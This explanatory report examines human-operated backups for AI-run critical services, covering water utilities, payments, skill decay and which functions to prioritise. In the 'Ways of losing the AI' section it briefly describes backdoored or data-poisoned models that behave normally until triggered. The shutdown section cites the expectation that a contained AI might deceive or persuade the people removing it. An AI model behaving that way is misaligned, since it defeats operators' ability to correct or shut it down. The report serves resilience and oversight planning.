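# Human-operated backups for critical functions run by AI

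## What does it mean to back up an AI-run function with people?

A human-operated backup consists of the people, tools and procedures that can deliver a service, at least in part, without the AI that normally runs it. Governments and companies are handing parts of power supply, payments, public administration, cyber-defence and research to AI systems. Any of these systems may fail or need to be switched off, and nobody yet knows how much of the work people could then take over. No complete plan for doing so exists, and most of the evidence comes from events that didn't involve AI, such as software outages and cyberattacks. A waterworks is a good first case because the work is physical and the time available for people to take over is easy to calculate.

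### A waterworks at three in the morning

Suppose a town's water utility lets an AI system decide which pumps run and when. The pumps use a great deal of electricity to lift water into a storage tank that supplies the town. Kley-Holsteg (2026), in *Risk-Aware Pump Control in Water Supply Systems*, built such a scheduler, a forecasting and optimisation model, and tested it in simulation on a German supplier's records. Its inputs are the volume in the tank and forecasts of demand and power prices. The utility buys its electricity a day ahead in an auction that closes at noon, and settles any difference between what it bought and what it used at a separate price. The best version saved up to 9% compared with a schedule that ignored prices, with a controlled increase in operational risk.

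Part of that risk depends on how much water is in the tank. Kley-Holsteg set a minimum water level high enough for the tank to last an hour with every pump stopped, even if demand matched the average of the worst 5% of forecast cases. A second, critical minimum follows the same rule for 45 minutes. Both minimums fall when forecast demand falls, so on a quiet night the tank may be lower and last no longer than usual. *Learning-Augmented Online Control for Decarbonizing Water Infrastructures* (2025), which discusses pump controllers in general, points out that a low tank is dangerous if a fire breaks out or the distribution system fails.

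Now suppose the scheduler stops at 3 a.m. The night operator has to notice, and then find out which systems have failed. If only the scheduler is down, the job is fairly easy. The ordinary control system, known as SCADA, still lets staff monitor and control equipment remotely, so the operator can start the pumps without regard to electricity prices and fill the tank before people wake up. The utility pays more for power that night. By noon someone also has to bid for the next day's electricity, or accept whatever the balancing market charges.

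It is much harder if the control system has failed too. A checklist from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2024) includes that failure among the possible effects of a cyber incident. *Back to Basics* (Trygar, 2022), a training session for water operators, collects specialists' advice for this situation. Staff need a way to read the tank level without a screen, such as a pressure gauge. They also need to know that each pound per square inch means 2.31 feet of water, so a reading of 13 means about 30 feet. They need to be able to reach each pump's hand/off/automatic switch, and the "hand" position must connect straight to a relay, because a switch wired through the failed controller won't work. They need printed records of flow rates, chemical doses and valve positions from days when the plant ran well. Above all, Trygar wants written procedures that a new hire could follow alone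 on shift.

That last demand comes from experience. Lightning wrecked the switchgear and control system of a plant that Trygar calls the Town of X-Ray while its newest and youngest operator was on duty alone. The operator followed the written procedures and kept up both water pressure and chemical feeds. *Planning for Success and Security*, from the Rural Community Assistance Partnership (RCAP), describes a small-town plant where the alarms went only to the regular operator, who was in hospital. The public works employee who stepped in found the chlorine tank dry and did not know the ratio for mixing more. Neither case involved AI, and the second involved the loss of an operator rather than of equipment. They are only two anecdotes, but they suggest that a stand-in's experience may matter less than what the regular staff wrote down beforehand.

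### Which services, and how much of them

A critical function is a service whose loss would soon endanger lives, public order or the economy. Supplying a town with water is critical because the town can hardly go a day without it, but billing for the water is not, because the bills can wait a month. The definition depends only on the harm that losing the service would cause, not on how well people could substitute for the AI.

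A backup rarely provides everything the normal system does. Degraded operation means running a function at reduced volume, speed or quality, as the town of Braham, Minnesota, did on July 27, 2026. According to Elisity, a company that sells security products, a cyberattack disabled the town's operating controls and took its treatment plant offline for about two hours. Braham relied on its water tower and asked residents to stop watering their lawns. However, ABC News' *Minnesota water systems hit with cyberattack, state officials say* (2026) reported that the state's IT agency said at the time that no city had asked residents to change their drinking water usage, so the accounts do not quite match. The attack was on ordinary controls and did not involve AI.

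Whether degraded operation is good enough depends on three quantities. Switchover time is how long it takes people to start delivering the service after the AI is lost. Manual capacity is the volume of work they can handle per hour or day. Impact tolerance is the longest or largest disruption that the public, or a regulator acting for it, judges bearable. A backup works if people take over before the disruption exceeds the tolerance and then handle enough work to keep it within that limit. Braham's tower gave people more time to take over, but a payment system or a power grid may have no comparable buffer.

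### A stop button is not a backup

Human oversight means that people watch, approve or stop an AI system, but those people may not be able to do its work. For example, an operator can stop an AI scheduler that is draining a tank, but the tank still needs to be refilled and the operator has no schedule for doing so.

*Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) sorts human involvement in critical infrastructure into four modes. The waterworks examples in the last column are illustrations.

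| Mode | What the person does | Typical use, in Sharma and Pursiainen | At the waterworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-in-the-loop | Approves each high-impact action before it happens | Restoring service after a failure | Signs off every pump schedule |
| Human-on-the-loop | Supervises, and can interrupt or take back control | Steady running, predictive maintenance | Watches the tank level and can override |
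| Human-in-command | Sets goals, safety limits and rules for escalation | Crises and disaster recovery | Sets the lowest tank level and the budget |
| Full automation (human-out-of-the-loop) | Nothing in routine operation | Balancing grid loads within milliseconds | Nobody on shift follows the pumps |

A person could fill any of these roles without being able to write a pump schedule. This is a particular problem for the supervisory mode, because its definition includes taking back control, which requires a skill that supervisors may never practice. Sharma and Pursiainen recognize the problem and call for simulation-based training and exercises. Approving each action probably maintains skill better than supervising does. *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, a joint guide from the American and Australian cybersecurity authorities (CISA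 and ASD's ACSC) and seven other agencies, lists the upkeep of human training among the benefits of keeping people in the loop. (Operational technology means the computers and controllers that run physical equipment such as pumps, breakers and valves.) The guide also warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they would need in an outage.

### Most functions in 2026 are assisted, not run

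A function is AI-assisted if people make the working decisions on an ordinary shift with an AI's advice, and AI-run if the AI makes them. Losing the AI lowers efficiency in the first case, perhaps by something like Kley-Holsteg's 9%. In the second, it leaves decisions that nobody on duty is used to making.

Most critical functions in 2026 are of the assisted kind. CISA and ASD's ACSC list mainly advisory uses for industrial plants, such as models that warn operators of equipment trouble, predict when maintenance is needed or recommend a course of action. Some local controllers also run small pre-trained models for jobs such as balancing loads. The agencies advise operators to limit how much AI actively controls equipment without a person in the loop, and not to use large language models for safety decisions. In the water industry, the maker of a tool that learns to tune dosing, flow and pressure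 presents it as help for operators, according to WaterWorld's *RLCore launches reinforcement learning tool for water system optimization*.

Research is further along than deployment. *WaterAdmin* (2026) describes a system in which language-model agents interpret conditions in a community and a second model sets pumps and valves directly, but its training took place in a simulator. One reason for the lag, according to *Learning-Augmented Online Control for Decarbonizing Water Infrastructures*, is that machine learning comes without performance guarantees, which hinders its use in real infrastructure. Still, the International Water Association's *GenAI and AgenticAI for Water Utilities* (2025) describes utilities as shifting towards prediction and "increasingly intelligent" operation.

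Most functions are not yet run entirely by AI, so a plan for people to take over an entire AI-run service is usually a plan for a more automated future. Many utilities still have a manual fallback. In a survey in *Massachusetts Public Water System Cybersecurity*, a high share of the systems that responded reported that they could run fully by hand, though their answers don't prove that they could do it in practice, especially at night. The practical worry is that a function can gradually go from AI-assisted to AI-run without anyone deciding that it should. For example, if an operator has accepted every recommendation for three years, the AI may in effect be running the function even though the operator is still formally responsible for the decisions.

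### Ways of losing the AI

An outage is the simplest loss because the system stops and everyone knows it. Noam's *Into the next generation of digital protection* recounts how a power failure at an outside supplier's data centre took down services of the internet company Cloudflare for two days in 2023. The failure had nothing to do with AI. People facing an outage can usually trust the last data they received, so they most need a short switchover time. They also need a plan for bringing the system back. At Cloudflare, too many services came back at once and overwhelmed the systems connected to them.

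Silent degradation is harder to handle because the system keeps answering on time while its answers get worse, so nobody gets a signal to take over. Suppose a new housing estate changes the town's water demand, and a scheduler trained on older data leaves the tank a little lower each morning. CISA and ASD's ACSC call this model drift. They recommend setting thresholds at which a plant switches back to non-AI systems and having staff check the AI against other evidence, including their own senses.

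Trygar describes a failure at a wastewater plant that closely resembles silent degradation, though it involved no AI. At about 5 p.m., a circuit board failed in the control system of "Zulu City". The equipment stopped, but three monitors froze and continued to show normal operation. Two successive operators skipped their walking rounds. At 6 a.m., a trainee arrived and asked why the place smelled so bad and was so quiet. The plant took more than three days to produce water fit for reuse again. Hand switches and procedures would not have helped overnight, because no one knew they were needed.

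If an attacker has corrupted the AI, the information that people would use to take over may also be false. Sharma and Pursiainen describe attackers who poison a model's training data or plant a backdoor, so that the model behaves normally until something triggers it. A tampered scheduler might run well all spring, then empty the tanks in the first heatwave. The backup therefore needs gauges, passwords and communications that the attacker cannot reach, and staff may have to cut connections they would rather keep. Elisity reports that during the July 2026 attacks, the Minnesota city of Plymouth disconnected cellular-linked equipment at two water towers and several wastewater lift stations and ran operations by hand. Working without remote links generally means sending people to each site.

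A supplier can also withdraw the AI because it goes bankrupt, ends the contract or has to obey an order from its own government. CISA and ASD's ACSC name no incident of this kind, but they remind operators that foreign companies answer to foreign law and that some devices with built-in AI may need an internet connection to work. They suggest asking whether a product can run on site without the supplier's cloud. The utility may get some notice of a withdrawal, which helps, but the AI may never return. People therefore have to do the work until a replacement is ready, and the utility needs its own copy of the settings and records that the supplier held.

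Correlated failure means that several services fail together because they share a model, supplier, network or power source. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. Noam reports that Delta Air Lines had to reset more than 40,000 servers by hand and cancelled over 5,000 flights in five days. The Minnesota attacks hit more than 30 water systems within two days, and *Minnesota water systems hit in cyberattacks said to reach seven states* (Shea, 2026) reports more victims in six other states. AI caused neither event, but both show a weakness in one of Trygar's better suggestions, asking a neighbouring utility for help. Neighbours in the same trouble have nobody to lend, and a relief crew large enough for one plant cannot staff thirty. A backup for correlated failure needs enough people to staff all the services that could fail at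 once.

### Switching it off on purpose

The remaining case is a deliberate shutdown because someone judges the AI unsafe. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) plans for hypothetical incidents in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and proposes shutting down particular computing clusters or cloud regions as one response. A water utility whose scheduler ran in one of these would lose it even if the schedules were faultless. The shutdown might also last a long time, because restarting too early brings the threat back. Gruetzemacher would therefore restart systems in a "safe mode" until someone verifies that the danger is gone.

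People taking over after such a shutdown cannot rely on the AI to help with the handover. If its developers suspect it of deception, its logs, forecasts and advice on running the pumps are suspect too. Gruetzemacher expects that a contained system might try to deceive or persuade the people removing it. The printed settings in the control room are more useful here than in any other case, provided that staff recorded them from the plant itself before the suspicion arose. A weaker AI model might provide some of the missing help if someone could vouch for it.

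Having a backup may also determine whether the shutdown happens at all. In the talk *Disaster Preparedness for AI Safety*, Tegan Maharaj, an AI safety researcher with a background in ecology, said "we should always have a working human backup" and argued for backups at every scale from the individual to the country. Without them, Maharaj argued, the economic cost would keep people from using an off switch. Maharaj's short talk did not cover how large such backups should be or who would pay for them. Gruetzemacher similarly argues that political leaders are more likely to authorise a shutdown if they expect its harm to be manageable, but prioritises food, medicine and power supplies and does not ask for standby operators.

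Others want something narrower. CISA and ASD's ACSC ask for failsafe mechanisms that return a process to conventional automation or manual control. Noam wants governments to require redundancy, recovery plans and a human-controlled kill switch for essential AI, but thinks attacks and breakdowns happen too fast for people to manage alone and expects protective AI to do much of the repair. That could well be right for an ordinary outage, but in a safety shutdown, the repair AI might run on the same model that was just shut down.

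## Which functions need a human backup most?

Trained standby staff are expensive, so a government that wants human-operated backups has to decide which functions get them first. A backup is most worth having where losing the service would do serious harm, nothing else can easily do the AI's work, and people could take over before the harm occurs. Governments' existing lists of vital services help with the first condition. These lists contain very little about AI or how fast people can work, so assessing the other two takes some analysis and simple arithmetic.

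### What the existing lists include

The obvious starting point for the United States is CISA's 2019 *National Critical Functions*, which lists 55 functions whose "disruption, corruption, or dysfunction would have a debilitating effect" on security, the economy or public health. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, counts nine that connect people (such as internet routing), nine that distribute things (such as electricity transmission), 24 that manage (such as elections and medical care) and 13 that supply (such as water).

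CISA's list does not rank the functions, and it includes housing and insurance alongside drinking water. The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology therefore recommended in its *Strategy for Cyber-Physical Resilience* (2024) that CISA set clear priorities for each sector and explain why each organisation that supports these functions matters.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Fragile Foundations Sprint* (2026), a US non-profit's 100-day project to help small and rural operators with few cybersecurity resources, cut the list much further. Its nine entries cover 14 of the 55 functions:

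- generating, transmitting and distributing electricity
- supplying water and managing wastewater
- medical care and access to medical records
- public safety
- preparing for and managing emergencies
- food for people and animals
- rail transport
- pipelines
- wired networks and internet routing

The institute selected only functions that directly keep people alive and healthy, so it dropped payments, banking, elections, law enforcement, the operation of government, cyber incident management, and research and development. It also dropped mobile networks and road transport, although ambulance crews need both. One of the project's working groups may still change the selection. The findings are scheduled to be presented on December 9, 2026, according to the institute's *100 Days Later* (2026).

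The short list leaves out courts. CISA doesn't name them either, though "enforce law" and "preserve constitutional rights" come close. Norway's planners included courts because they used a different test. The Norwegian Directorate for Civil Protection's *Vital functions in society* (2017) counts a function as vital if losing it for seven days or less would endanger the population, assuming that some emergency happens during that time. Its 14 vital functions include law and order (with the courts), financial services (with payments) and weather forecasting. A later white paper from the Norwegian Government uses the same 14 and notes that two EU directives on the security of critical organisations cover research, which the Norwegian list does not. None of these lists, including the short list, names the monitoring of treaties.

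Much of the disagreement arises because the planners assumed disruptions of different lengths. People can die within hours of losing power or medical care. A week without payments or courts may also do serious damage, and a halt in research or treaty monitoring could matter after some months. The institute's short list probably suits a cyberattack that lasts a few days. A safety shutdown of AI systems could last much longer, and then the functions the institute left out would also need backups.

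A list also needs limits on how much disruption is acceptable, which are impact tolerances for a whole society, because a backup plan can't be judged adequate without them. The President's Council proposed that each sector set a minimum of the form "no more than X people" without a service "for more than Y days", but left the numbers to the sectors. *Status Update on the National Critical Functions* (Kolasky, 2021) gave an example from CISA's own planning of 100,000 customers without power for more than 48 hours.

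### Finding the AI inside a service

An AI rarely runs a whole function. It usually does one job within the function, and that job may look unimportant until it stops. By 2021, according to Kolasky, CISA had divided its 55 functions into 3,319 sub-functions to find such weak points.

The President's Council describes three cases, none involving AI, in which the failure of a supporting system stopped a service that could otherwise have run. In 2021, ransomware hit the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, and the operators, unsure how far the attack had spread, halted 5,500 miles of fuel pipeline for four days. In December 2022, Southwest Airlines cancelled 16,700 flights after an outdated system for reassigning crews collapsed. A month later, about 9,000 flights in the US ran late because of a failure in the system that sends pilots the safety notices they must have before takeoff. A water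 utility can wait a month for its bills, but the Colonial case shows that a billing failure can still shut down a service if staff don't understand how the systems connect.

*The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) proposes a five-step method for finding and ranking such components when they are AI systems. Shelby, a computer scientist at Oxford, wrote it for British and European financial firms, but most of it also applies to other functions.

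The first step is for the firm to list every AI component that each important service relies on, including those inside purchased products. Shelby expects these lists to be incomplete at first, because staff often add AI to a workflow without telling the people who keep the register.

The next step is to rate each component for criticality and substitutability. Criticality is how badly the service would suffer if the component failed. The substitutability ratings are "substitutable" if the firm could switch to another model or supplier with acceptable effort, "degradable" if the service could fall back on staff or simple rules and stay within its impact tolerance, and "irreducible" if there is no workable fallback.

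The two ratings together give four tiers. Tier 1 contains highly critical components with no fallback. The board should know about these, and the firm should try to engineer a substitute. Tier 2 contains highly critical components with a fallback, and the main task is to rehearse it. Tier 3 contains minor components with no fallback, which need watching because people may find more important uses for them. Tier 4 contains minor components that are easy to replace and need only ordinary monitoring.

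The third step is to set a tolerance for wrong answers as well as for outages. Shelby gives the example of a credit model that silently degrades as the lender enters a new market and the applicants change. A firm that measures only downtime would record no failure. Suppose the model handles 100 applications an hour around the clock and starts getting an extra 2% of them wrong, which is 48 more bad decisions a day. The firm needs to decide in advance how many it will accept before people take over. Those people will have to correct the earlier mistakes while also handling new applications.

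The fourth step is to check that the fallback would work in practice. Shelby argues that a written plan is no safeguard without the resources to carry it out. Human oversight counts as a backup only if the firm has enough staff for the manual process and they can still do it without the AI and practise it often enough. Otherwise the component belongs in Tier 1, regardless of what is written in the register.

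Finally, the firm looks at everything that depends on each supplier. One AI provider might support a customer-service assistant, some office tools and a document reader. None of these is vital alone, but losing all three at once could be serious.

### A payments example

Shelby applies the method to a payments firm that replaces its fixed-rule software for detecting suspicious transactions with a machine-learning model. If the firm keeps the old rules in working order, the model has a fallback and belongs in Tier 2. If the firm has scrapped them and has no other way to do the job, the model belongs in Tier 1, and the firm has accepted a serious dependency, perhaps without discussing it. Shelby suggests that the firm monitor the model for declines in performance that could otherwise go unnoticed, plan for its loss and perhaps maintain a set of fallback rules.

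People alone could hardly check every payment in a large system. They could check the payments that a set of rules flagged, so the human backup depends on somebody having kept the old rule-based software. By contrast, Shelby puts a customer-service assistant in Tier 2 as long as the firm keeps a staffed contact centre that can take over the queries. The firm may be tempted to cut the contact centre because the assistant works so well, and at some point the remaining staff can no longer cope with the volume.

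The examples are invented, and Shelby doesn't report a trial of the method at a real firm. Shelby also concedes that the ratings are qualitative, that a single firm can't see how many others depend on the same model, and that an outside model is hard to monitor because it may change without notice. Another weakness is that managers have a reason to be optimistic, since calling a component "degradable" moves it out of the tier that the board watches. They can easily claim that staff could cope if nobody has to show how many cases staff can handle.

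The method also starts from the services that matter to a firm's regulators and customers, which may not be the ones that matter most to the public. It would help to choose the services from the lists of critical functions, then use Shelby's ratings to identify the AI components that most need a backup.

### How long could people keep up?

Whether a human backup would work depends partly on whether people can work fast enough. Suppose a public office uses an AI to decide applications, and applications keep arriving after the AI stops. Let D be the number of new applications per hour, M the number staff can decide by hand per hour, s the number of hours it takes to switch over to staff, and B the largest backlog the office can tolerate.

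For the first s hours nobody decides anything, so D·s cases pile up. After that the staff handle M cases an hour, and the backlog grows by D − M an hour. It reaches the limit at

t = s + (B − D·s)/(D − M)

hours after the AI stops. For example, take 100 new cases an hour, a switchover time of two hours and a tolerable backlog of 1,000 cases. By the time staff start, 200 cases are waiting, which leaves room for 800 more. If the staff can handle 40 an hour, the backlog grows by 60 an hour and reaches the limit after about 15 hours. If they can handle 80 an hour, the office has 42 hours. Doubling the manual capacity nearly triples the time.

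The backup is good enough if t is longer than the outage. If people can work as fast as cases arrive, the backlog stops growing and the office can carry on indefinitely. If the switchover takes longer than B/D, here ten hours, the office passes its limit before anyone starts work. The switchover time has to include the time it takes to notice the failure. At the wastewater plant in Trygar's account, frozen monitors hid a breakdown for about 13 hours, which would already be too long for this office.

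Long outages are much harder to cover. To stay within the limit for a week, the office would need to handle just over 95 cases an hour, almost as many as the AI did. A tolerable backlog allows time for a repair, but it helps little if the AI is unavailable for a month.

The office can do better by handling urgent cases first. Suppose 30 of every 100 cases are urgent. Sixty urgent cases are waiting when the staff start, and at 40 cases an hour they can clear that backlog in six hours while keeping up with new urgent cases, though the other cases have to wait. The Norwegian directorate makes this kind of choice in advance for health care by counting emergency medicine, maternity care and treatment that can't be postponed among the vital services. Deciding what may wait is probably the easiest way to improve a backup, but somebody with authority has to do it before the outage.

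The formula assumes that demand and the pace of work stay constant. In a real outage, people may apply again because they heard nothing, and tired staff slow down. Manual capacity may also be smaller than planned. If two offices lose the same AI and both planned to call the same relief team, each might process only 20 cases an hour instead of 40, and the time would fall from 15 hours to 12.

A similar calculation works for anything a utility can store. For a water tank, B is the usable water, D is the town's demand and M is the amount people can pump under manual control. The calculation fails for work that can't queue. A power grid's frequency stays steady only while generation matches consumption from moment to moment, so automatic equipment has to make the adjustments. People can still decide which districts lose power, bring reserve plants into service, or restart the grid after a total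 blackout. Emergency calls can't wait either, but people can answer them immediately if they are already on shift.

### Functions that depend on each other

Some functions deserve a backup early because so many others need them. The table traces the main connections.

| What fails | What it affects next | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Water and sewage, financial services, communications, health care, crisis management | Norwegian Directorate for Civil Protection |
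| Electricity or water supply to data centres | AI services | Pendleton and colleagues |
| Fibre links and internet exchanges | Users' access to AI, even if the data centre still has power | ARI |
| A widely used AI model or its supplier | Every service built on it, possibly all at once | ARI; Shelby |
| AI used in infrastructure | Management of the grid, transport safety, protection of communications networks | Pendleton and colleagues |

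Electricity appears at the top of the table and again, through the grid's use of AI, at the bottom. In *Load-Bearing*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) describe this loop, in which AI needs power, water and telecommunications, while the grid, transport and communications networks increasingly need AI. They expect AI to replace human workers gradually, leaving fewer chances for people to step in or reverse course.

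*The Invisible Backbone* (2026), a report by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), describes some ways the loop could break. ARI is an advocacy group that wants the US government to treat AI itself as critical infrastructure. According to the report, most AI data centres have only short-term backup power. Fibre cables, power lines and roads often share the same corridors, so one storm or digging accident can cut several at once. A cluster of data centres can also destabilise the region's power system if it disconnects suddenly during a grid disturbance, because so much demand is lost at once.

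Suppose a storm brings down a transmission line and the fibre beside it. A grid operator that relies on a distant AI model to plan repairs would lose the model when it had the most repairs to plan. The people who take over can't count on mobile phones or online manuals either. Running the AI on the operator's own site, with its own power, would make it less dependent on the grid and the fibre, but the site would still need a backup for faults in the model itself.

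Electricity and communications are therefore strong candidates for the first human backups, even though AI still mostly assists with them. Payments may deserve higher priority than they usually get. Pendleton and colleagues contrast a failed model at a bank, which might send someone a needless fraud alert, with a failed control system at a utility, which might cut off power or water. That seems to understate the risk at banks. Shelby points out that a transaction monitor can drift and start letting bad payments through, or blocking good ones, without going offline. If many banks used the same model, a lot of people might be unable to pay for food.

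### Fifteen or so functions compared

How soon harm follows an AI failure largely determines what kind of backup makes sense. If harm comes within seconds, people are too slow and the backup has to be another automatic system. If it comes within minutes, the people have to be on duty already, as dispatchers and doctors are. A delay of hours or days leaves time to call in trained staff from home or from other jobs. If harm takes weeks, an organisation may be able to recruit and train people after the AI fails, as long as someone still knows how to do the work.

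By that measure, funding for standby staff should probably go first to jobs where a failure causes harm within minutes or hours, especially in electricity, communications, water and emergency care. Cyber-defence deserves similar priority if AI handles most of the alerts. Courts, pensions and research can manage with a smaller reserve, but they still need written procedures and a few people who have done the work themselves.

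The times in the table are rough estimates that assume a function has lost its AI and has no other fallback. The minimum services mostly follow the Norwegian directorate's definitions. The minimum services for pensions, treaties and research are suggestions, because the directorate sets no specific minimum for them.

| Domain | Function | Time until harm | Can work queue? | Minimum service people must sustain |
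|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical services | Electricity | Seconds for grid balance, hours for many users | No | Rationed power, with vital services first |
| Physical services | Drinking water | An hour to a day, depending on the tank | Yes, while stored water lasts | A minimum supply, even if people have to boil it |
| Physical services | Communications | Minutes | Messages can, emergency calls cannot | The emergency network and basic public services |
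| Physical services | Medical care | Minutes for emergencies | Only the less urgent cases | Treatment that prevents death, lasting disability or severe pain |
| Physical services | Fire and rescue dispatch | Minutes | No | Immediate help for people in danger |
| Physical services | Rail and air traffic control | Seconds for moving traffic, days for delayed goods | Yes, once traffic has stopped safely | A safe stop, then essential journeys |
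| Payments and goods | Payments | Hours to days | Bank transfers can, shop purchases hardly | Access to cash or some other means of payment |
| Payments and goods | Food supply | Days | Yes, while stocks last | Something close to a normal diet |
| Payments and goods | Fuel supply | Days | Yes, while stocks last | Enough fuel for organisations and households |
| Government | Pensions and benefits | Days after a missed payment | Yes, until the payment date | Payments on time, even if the amounts are approximate |
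| Government | Courts | A day or two for people in custody, months for many civil cases | Mostly | Protection from unlawful detention, and trials for serious crimes |
| Government | Treaty monitoring | Weeks, or hours in a crisis | Mostly | Basic inspections and direct contact between governments |
| Security | Cyber-defence | Minutes to hours | Alerts can, attacks cannot | Detecting intrusions, limiting damage and restoring vital systems |
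| Security | Military warning and command | Minutes | No | Watching for an attack and being able to respond |
| Knowledge | Weather and flood warnings | Hours | No, because a late warning is useless | Warnings that protect life |
| Knowledge | Research and stored knowledge | Months, or days in an epidemic | Yes | Readable records and the ability to identify a new disease |

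## Why do people and institutions lose the ability to work without AI?

Backup plans tend to assume that staff can still work as fast as they did before the AI arrived. If they can't, the plan may fail quickly. In the earlier example of a public office, halving the staff's pace cut the time before the backlog grew too large from 42 hours to about 15. Skill decay is the loss of the ability to do a task that a person or organisation no longer practises. Researchers were warning about it long before modern AI. Their warnings are plausible, but the evidence is thinner and more mixed than one might expect.

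### Bainbridge's ironies

The classic argument comes from the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about process plants with some examples from aircraft. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate. Operators do the rest, and they must also watch the system and take over when it goes wrong. They therefore have to handle rare, difficult cases without the practice they used to get from routine work.

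Taking over requires manual skill. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level with a few well-timed actions, while a novice overshoots and the output swings around the target. Operators who have spent years only monitoring the plant may control it like novices. They also can't easily tell whether the swings come from the fault or from their own clumsy corrections. Something has usually gone wrong by the time they take over, so they need more skill than on an ordinary day.

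Taking over a plant from an automated system requires knowledge of how the plant behaves, which people acquire by running it and seeing the results. They recall this knowledge less easily if they seldom use it, and Bainbridge expected people to retain little from classroom teaching without practical exercises. Even a skilled operator needs an up-to-date picture of the process. Operators of manual plants sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. Someone called to an emergency doesn't have that time, so switchover can be slow even when operators have forgotten nothing.

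Watching the automation is a poor substitute for practice, because people can't effectively monitor a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it.

Two of Bainbridge's conclusions matter for AI. The operators of the first automated plants had learned on manual ones, but their successors would not have that experience. And the better the automation works, the less often operators have to step in, so the most successful systems may need the most operator training. Bainbridge relied on a handful of earlier studies and on reasoning about the operator's job, so the paper is best treated as a set of predictions.

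### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

The most direct tests with real AI come from colonoscopy, where software can mark possible growths on the live video. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced such a tool in late 2021 and used it only on some days. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before the tool was introduced, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without AI. The fall was 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and adjusting for the patients' age and sex barely changed the result.

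That is a large drop, but a before-and-after comparison can't show that the AI caused it. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on January 1, 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of procedures in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors or different patients could also have lowered the detection rate. The rate fell most at the two centres where it had started highest, perhaps because an unusually good period was followed by an ordinary one.

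Even with the AI on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than they had found without it a few months earlier. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that exposure to AI had lowered the unaided rate, making the tool look more helpful than it was. It seems equally possible that something else had lowered both rates.

Even if the AI caused the decline, the doctors probably hadn't forgotten how to find adenomas. They had almost 28 years of experience on average and still did nearly half of their colonoscopies without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated, less focused and less responsible when making decisions without the tool. That would still harm patients, but attention may return much faster than a lost skill, especially once everyone knows that the AI is gone.

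Norwegian doctors showed no such decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they used AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of patients before they used AI and 27.2% after they stopped. The seven less experienced doctors found one in 31.9% of patients before AI, 39.5% with it, and 36.3% after it was removed. Once the researchers adjusted for differences between the patients, the less experienced doctors' final rate was indistinguishable from their first, so they had not lost skill or clearly gained any.

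This trial is better evidence about what happens when an AI is taken away, because the doctors spent a whole phase without it. But three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. The trial also didn't count polyps under 5 millimetres, although AI helps doctors find polyps that small. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies, so the disagreement isn't between opposing groups of researchers.

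*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a 2025 editorial, reports that a third study also found no decline. Okumura and colleagues followed one centre for three years and compared more than 4,700 matched cases. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas even improved in procedures without AI. However, the research team included developers of the AI system. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, treats the Polish result as an early signal that needs confirmation.

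Experienced specialists who use AI part of the time probably lose little skill, at least over a few months. The clinics in these studies chose when to use the tools, so none of the studies looked at work after an AI failure. The studies also didn't test people who had gone years without doing the task themselves, and such people might make up most of a standby workforce.

### Longer gaps and missing foundations

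An accounting firm came closer to that situation, though its software was not AI. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* summarises a 2018 study of the firm by Tapani Rinta-Kahila, an information-systems researcher, and colleagues. The accountants had used an automated system for more than a decade, and when it was no longer available, they found they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. We can't judge from one firm how common this is, but a decade without practice is a much harsher test than three months of partial AI use.

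Pilots have worked with automation for even longer, again mostly without AI. *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) cites research on airline pilots who fly by hand for only 5 to 15 minutes per flight. In simulators, 38–44% failed basic tests of situational awareness, losing track of what was happening around them. According to the paper, pilots kept their motor skills and lost mainly the mental skills that automation had taken over completely. Yet one of the two studies it cites for this, by Haslbeck and Hoermann, says in its title that automation "erodes fine-motor flying skills". Either result would fit Bainbridge's argument, but a trainer would need to know which is right.

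Newcomers may never learn the skills in the first place. In a trial by the AI company Anthropic, which Scientific American also describes, 52 software engineers did a basic coding task, half of them with an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The AI group did particularly badly on questions about diagnosing errors, which someone taking over from a faulty system has to do. The trial measured learning from a single task, so it isn't direct evidence of skill decay, but it does support Bainbridge's concern about the second generation of operators.

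How much ability people lose may depend heavily on the AI's design. Park and colleagues cite an experiment in which students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 later scored 17% lower than other students on an exam taken without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers removed the gap.

### What organisations lose besides individual skill

An organisation can keep several skilled people and still be unable to do the work without AI. *AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026) uses the term "capability debris" for the loss of human judgement and expertise that remains after an AI is withdrawn. The organisation may have too few skilled staff, nobody may remember the unwritten parts of the job, and people may no longer trust their own decisions. Managers often don't anticipate these problems because they expect the old abilities to come back by themselves.

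Frimpong's two main cases are real AI failures, but neither demonstrates this loss of ability. Amazon abandoned an experimental hiring tool that had learned to mark down women's applications. Frimpong acknowledges that nobody has published evidence of how the tool affected recruiters' judgement. In the Netherlands, the tax authority, which used a risk-scoring algorithm, falsely accused about 26,000 families of fraud. The official inquiry documented the harm to families and the authority's misconduct, but Frimpong cites nothing from it about officials forgetting how to assess claims. The accounting firm is better evidence for capability debris, although it lost ordinary software rather than AI.

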